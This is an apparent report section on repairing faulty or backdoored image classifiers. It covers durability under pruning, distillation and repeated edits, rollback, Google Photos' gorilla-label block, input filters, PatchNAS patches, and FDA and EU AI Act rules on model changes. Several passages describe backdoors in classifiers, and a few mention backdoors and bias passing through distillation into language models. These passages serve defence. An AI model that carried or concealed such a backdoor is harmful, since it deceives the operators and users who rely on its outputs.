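There is a little more evidence on whether a fix survives pruning, which makes a network smaller. In *PruneForget*, Tai, Zheng and Yeh (2026) had CIFAR-10 classifiers forget a random tenth of their training images. After pruning, these classifiers behaved much like ones that had been retrained without the images and then pruned. But a classifier that had never unlearned anything also came within 0.43 points of the retrained and pruned ones on average, so the test could hardly have detected a failure.

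Pruning a model after a fairness repair could create a new gap between groups. *Model Compression Techniques in Biometrics Applications* (2024), a survey, describes a facial-expression classifier in which pruning widened the difference in accuracy between men and women, while 8-bit quantisation left fairness about the same. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) found that careful pruning can avoid added bias even when it removes up to 90% of the weights. Neither result concerns a model already repaired for bias.

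Distillation trains a new, usually smaller network to copy the old one's answers. Distilling on clean data usually doesn't copy a backdoor, because the data doesn't contain the trigger, but *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that it sometimes can. Bias is more likely to be copied, since it affects answers on ordinary inputs. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) notes that a biased language model passes its bias on to the model that learns from it. A fairness repair that changed the old model's answers should be passed on in the same way.

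### One repair after another

A second repair can undo the first. When two rank-one edits change the same layer, the second disturbs the first to the extent that their keys overlap. If they overlap, the owner can solve for new weights that satisfy both corrections. An edit to an earlier layer can also disturb the first repair by changing the key it was built for.

In language models, the damage from repeated edits builds up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes two phases. The model first slowly loses earlier edits and some of its general ability, then collapses and becomes practically useless.

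Models that handle both images and text show much the same pattern. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy had dropped sharply by the 50th edit, and for two methods it was almost zero by the 250th. Methods that changed the weights did much better on their latest edits than on their earliest. *VLKEB* (2024) likewise found that fine-tuned models tend to lose earlier edits, while a method that stored its corrections outside the model kept them.

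No comparable test seems to exist for ordinary classifiers. Sinitsin and colleagues made a thousand edits to a classifier, but started each one from the original model. Until someone tests a long series of successive fixes, the company should keep the repair set and held-out tests from every past fix and rerun them all after each new fix.

### Protecting old behaviour can protect a backdoor

Continual learning is the study of how to train a network on new tasks without losing the old ones. Its methods preserve whatever the network has learned, so they may help repairs last, but they also preserve faults. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* that this applies to all the main types of method.

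Some methods restrict changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, which also protects any backdoor that already uses those weights. Others store old examples and train on them again, so a poisoned image among them reinforces the backdoor each time. A third approach adds new parts to the network for each task and freezes the old parts, including any backdoor they contain.

The penalty that Yan and colleagues use to prevent negative flips carries the same risk, because it pushes the new model to agree with the old one. The company should therefore compare each update with the repaired classifier, never with the one it bought. Even then, if the repair only suppressed the backdoor, the penalty does not push the network to remove what remains. BI-BAU handles this conflict by protecting only the weights that matter for clean images and pushing against those that matter for its estimated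 triggers. This works only to the extent that the two sets of weights can be told apart, and its large accuracy losses came from attacks designed to make them overlap.

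## When is it better to leave the weights alone?

A change to the weights can make correct answers wrong, and later training can undo the change. An operator in a hurry may prefer not to edit the weights. They can instead restore an earlier version, switch off the class that causes the trouble, filter out suspect inputs, pass doubtful cases to a person, or add a separate component that overrides the model.

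### Restoring an earlier version

Rollback puts a previous version of the model back into use. It can take minutes if the company has kept the old file and the software that runs it, and nobody has to know what triggers the fault or collect a repair set. If an update introduced the fault, the old version never had it, so rollback meets the criteria of efficacy and generalisation.

Reverting to the old model loses whatever the update improved. If the road-sign company's current model is 97.5% accurate and the old one 96.8%, reverting adds about 88 errors on the GTSRB test images. Reverting is therefore weak on preservation, and the number of negative flips will probably be higher than 88. Durability depends on the data, since the backdoor will return if the company trains its next version on the same poisoned photographs.

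An operator whose first version was faulty has nothing to go back to. Google was in roughly that position in 2015.

### Google Photos and the blocked label

A couple of months after Google launched its Photos app, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google stopped the app from giving anything that label. In a 2023 New York Times article held in the AI Incident Database, two former Google employees said the error occurred because the training data contained too few photographs of Black people and Google had asked too few employees to try the feature before its release.

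A program can block a label by ignoring that class and choosing the next best, or by discarding the answer whenever that class scores highest. Suppose a photograph of a person scores 5 for "gorilla", 4 for "chimpanzee" and 3 for "person". Ignoring "gorilla" would label the person "chimpanzee", which is also insulting, while discarding the answer would leave the photograph unlabelled. Google told WIRED that it had blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" as well.

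When WIRED tested the app, it could still find baboons. The New York Times repeated the test in 2023 with 44 images, as PetaPixel reported in *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). Some of the pictures showed primates, but the app found only animals such as cats and kangaroos, and no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, so the block had apparently grown. A Google spokesman said the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". By March 2026 the app had a new search based on Google's Gemini models, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026). There seems to be no public test of whether that search still leaves out primates.

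By the formal definition used earlier, the block repaired the fault completely. No photograph of a person can receive the label, whatever the lighting or pose, so the measure of the fault is exactly zero. Average accuracy barely drops because gorillas are rare in family albums, even though the app now fails on every gorilla. The block is also durable, because retraining the network cannot remove a rule that sits outside it.

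However, the block doesn't change the network's tendency to confuse some people with apes, and another feature that uses the same internal values could still reveal it. The block also makes it hard for outsiders to judge progress. When WIRED uploaded more than 10,000 pictures from facial-recognition research and searched them for "African american", the only result was a grazing antelope. That may show that the app still handled photographs of Black people badly, or only that Google had become cautious about labelling race.

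I still think the block was defensible. Suppose users store a billion photographs of Black people and a repaired model mislabels one in ten million. That would be a hundred more insults, and no weight repair described so far can guarantee a rate of zero on photographs that nobody has listed. A missing gorilla label inconveniences a user very little. Blocking makes sense when the operator can do without the class and cannot tolerate the error even rarely. Eight years is a long time for a stopgap, but it fits the evidence cited by Hanna and colleagues that emergency updates often become permanent.

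### Filtering inputs and abstaining

A road-sign reader must recognise speed limits, so the company might check the images instead. An input filter looks for the trigger and blocks suspect images before the system acts on the classifier's answer. It leaves the weights alone and still works after the company retrains the classifier. Efficacy is easy to achieve on the stickers used to build the filter, but generalisation is harder because the filter must also recognise stickers that are faded, crooked or half in shadow.

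The filter's main drawback is false alarms. Suppose one sign in 10,000 carries the sticker, and the filter catches 95% of those but also stops 2% of ordinary signs. Out of a million signs, it would catch 95 of the 100 with stickers and stop about 20,000 others. Checking those false alarms at one minute each would take a person more than 330 hours.

Abstention means passing a case to a person, usually when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. This helps with blurred or unusual images, but it is a poor defence against a backdoor. Gu and colleagues' network was 95% confident when it misread the stop sign with the Post-it note, so even a 90% threshold would have let the answer through.

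When a model abstains, it adds no wrong answers, but it withholds some right ones and someone has to take over. A clinic can ask a dermatologist to look at a doubtful lesion the same afternoon, whereas a car approaching a junction can hand over only to its driver. If the model abstains more often for one group, that group waits longer for decisions, even if the final decisions are equally accurate.

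### Overriding the model

The simplest override, a lookup table of correct answers, easily meets the efficacy and preservation criteria but does not generalise. REASSURE's patches generalise only slightly better, and a learned add-on is meant to improve on them.

*PatchNAS* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds a small patch network to classifiers that fail in bad conditions such as fog or camera noise. The original network stays frozen, and the patch acts only when a gate predicts that the classifier is about to make a mistake.

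To build the gate, they divide the classifier into stages, each a group of consecutive layers, and attach a small probe to each stage that tries to predict the class from that stage's output. They then score stage S on image x by

f(S, x) = average over the weights θ in S of (∂ log p / ∂θ)²,

where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct class. A high score means that small changes to that stage would strongly affect the answer. Nobody knows the correct class once the system is running, so the gate learns to predict these scores from the stage outputs. If the predicted scores add up to more than a set threshold, the patch corrects the stage with the highest one:

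new output = stage's output + patch(stage's input).

The best design for the patch depends on the conditions, so a program tries 200 random designs on unlabelled images from the place where the classifier operates. It tests them on tasks that need no labels, such as working out how far an image has been rotated. Fang and colleagues then train the chosen patch on a small set of labelled failures (100 for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet) and the ordinary training images that set off the gate.

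Fang and colleagues tested the method on 15 kinds of noise. The table shows the share of held-out failures that each repair corrected, averaged over the kinds of noise. The earlier methods all retrain the whole network. The last column is calculated from the number of images they used to train each patch.

| Network | Best earlier method | PatchNAS | Size of add-on, relative to network | Ordinary training images that set off the gate |
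|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 31.15% | 37.38% | 13.21% | 5.5% |
| WRN-40-2 | 31.93% | 35.13% | 7.59% | 5.2% |
| DenseNet | 32.23% | 34.37% | 23.18% | 3.2% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 21.24% | 23.26% | 8.06% | 3.5% |

PatchNAS did slightly better than retraining and was much faster, repairing most of the networks within ten minutes once the probes and the pool of patch designs were ready. But it left about two thirds of the failures uncorrected, or three quarters on MobileNet-V2. When all 15 kinds of noise were mixed, it also corrected fewer failures on WRN-40-2 (30.28%) than AugMix, a way of retraining on distorted images (34.61%).

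Fang and colleagues say that performance on normal images will not degrade because the original network stays intact, but this is true only of images that don't set off the gate. For most kinds of noise, the gate gave a failing image a higher score than a normal one in more than 90% of pairs, which is good but still allows false alarms. If it reacted to 3% to 5% of ordinary road signs, the patch would alter the processing of roughly 380 to 630 of the GTSRB test images. Most of these might still be classified correctly, but the company would have to check.

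The experiments cover only natural noise, so they don't show whether a gate could learn to recognise a yellow sticker. Two newer methods, DeepProv (2025) and FIRE (2026), also correct a model while it runs, and FIRE is designed for backdoors.

### US rules for medical devices

In some industries the operator also needs permission to change the model. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before it makes a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a medical device. For AI devices, the manufacturer can get permission in advance through a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make the changes it lists without a new application.

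According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The current version, issued in August 2025, keeps these three parts. The guidance is not legally binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its own authorised plan may be breaking the law.

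Under the 2024 text, the manufacturer should set its pass marks beforehand and use test data that was not used in training, generally from different sites. It should compare the changed device with both the original and the most recent version, and check high-risk groups of patients separately. If the change fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release the change.

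One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a patient monitor that gives too many false alarms. Its maker may retrain the model to reduce them, as long as the model's sensitivity to real emergencies stays within a set margin of the original device's. This is close to the formal repair problem because it sets a target for reducing the fault and limits how much sensitivity can be lost. Comparing each new version with the original device also prevents small losses in sensitivity from adding up unnoticed.

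A small weight edit could fit into such a plan. The FDA lists "only a certain set of coefficients" among the parts of a model that a manufacturer might change, and it asks how the manufacturer will make sure that the change does not affect other functions. It also asks about plans for rolling back an update. But a plan has to describe specific changes in advance, and a hot fix usually repairs a fault that nobody foresaw. A manufacturer could perhaps plan in advance to stop a skin-lesion classifier from relying on objects beside the lesion, but it is unclear whether the FDA would find that specific enough.

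The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes covers unplanned fixes to devices that were cleared as substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It lists "hot fix" among the terms for a design change. A change that only restores the device to its cleared specification probably needs no new application. A change meant to improve safety significantly, for example by reducing a known risk, probably does. Removing a dangerous backdoor seems to fit both descriptions, but the FDA gives priority to the second, so the manufacturer should expect to apply. Rolling back to the cleared version looks easier to justify as a restoration.

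### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The EU AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider must first complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that later changes are judged against this assessment. A change is likely to be a "substantial modification" if the assessment did not anticipate it and it affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The changed system may then need a new assessment. A customer who makes such a change by editing a model they bought may take on the provider's legal duties.

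The number of altered weights does not by itself determine whether a repair counts. A rank-one edit that the provider planned and assessed in advance would probably not count, while an unplanned edit that shifted error rates between men and women might. A change that leaves the network alone might also count. In one of Schnurr's examples, a personnel department uses the vendor's own settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for its shortlist. This may change the system's risks even though its code and training data stay the same. Blocking a class or adjusting a threshold could raise the same question.

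Schnurr also describes a hospital where one program's risk scores feed into two others, one that advises on anaesthesia and one that monitors patients for complications after surgery. The first program's maker improves it under a plan declared in advance, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. But the other two programs now receive scores unlike those they were tested on. The one that monitors for complications may get worse without being changed itself, and a preservation test on the repaired model alone wouldn't detect this.

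The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss gives 2 August 2028 as the date for the other high-risk systems, which are AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Official guidelines on substantial modification were still being prepared in June 2026.

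### The road-sign company's choice

Suppose first that the backdoor seems to have arrived with the supplier's last update, and the company still has the earlier version. It should test that version with yellow stickers, in case the backdoor is older than it seems. If the attack success rate is below 5% and accuracy is 96.8%, the old version meets both of the company's limits, and the company has no reason to edit the poisoned one. It should restore the old version the same day, and can then train it further on photographs from sources it trusts.

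If the old version is only 95% accurate, below the required 96.5%, the company could run both versions and accept an answer only when they agree. They would usually disagree on a stickered stop sign, so the company wouldn't need a filter designed to recognize the sticker. Whenever the versions disagree, at least one is wrong, so they can disagree on at most 5% + 2.5% = 7.5% of ordinary signs, the sum of their error rates. They can agree on a wrong answer for at most 2.5%, because both must be wrong. This approach requires a second network in every car and leaves more signs unread.

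Now suppose the supplier delivered the model already poisoned, and the attacker's class is the 80 km/h limit. If all 43 signs were equally common, blocking that class would lower accuracy by about 2.3 points, more than the one point allowed. A filter is better, and it needs to check only the images that the model classifies as 80 km/h. At the false-alarm rate used above, it would stop about 465 ordinary signs in a million instead of 20,000.

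The filter replaces a wrong answer with no answer, which is still dangerous at a junction. The program could also paint over the yellow patch in the image and run the classifier again. If the classifier then reliably returns "stop" in road tests, including at dusk and from an angle, the company can leave the weights alone for now.

If it does not, the company has to change the weights. Since it knows the trigger, it can briefly fine-tune the model on stickered signs with their correct labels. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, this repair survived retuning for most attacks but lowered accuracy by about three points, so the company must measure the drop in its own model's accuracy before release. Until a repaired model passes, the filter should stay in place and the car should warn its driver whenever the filter blocks a sign. If the filter also proves unreliable on the road, the company should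 switch the sign reader off.
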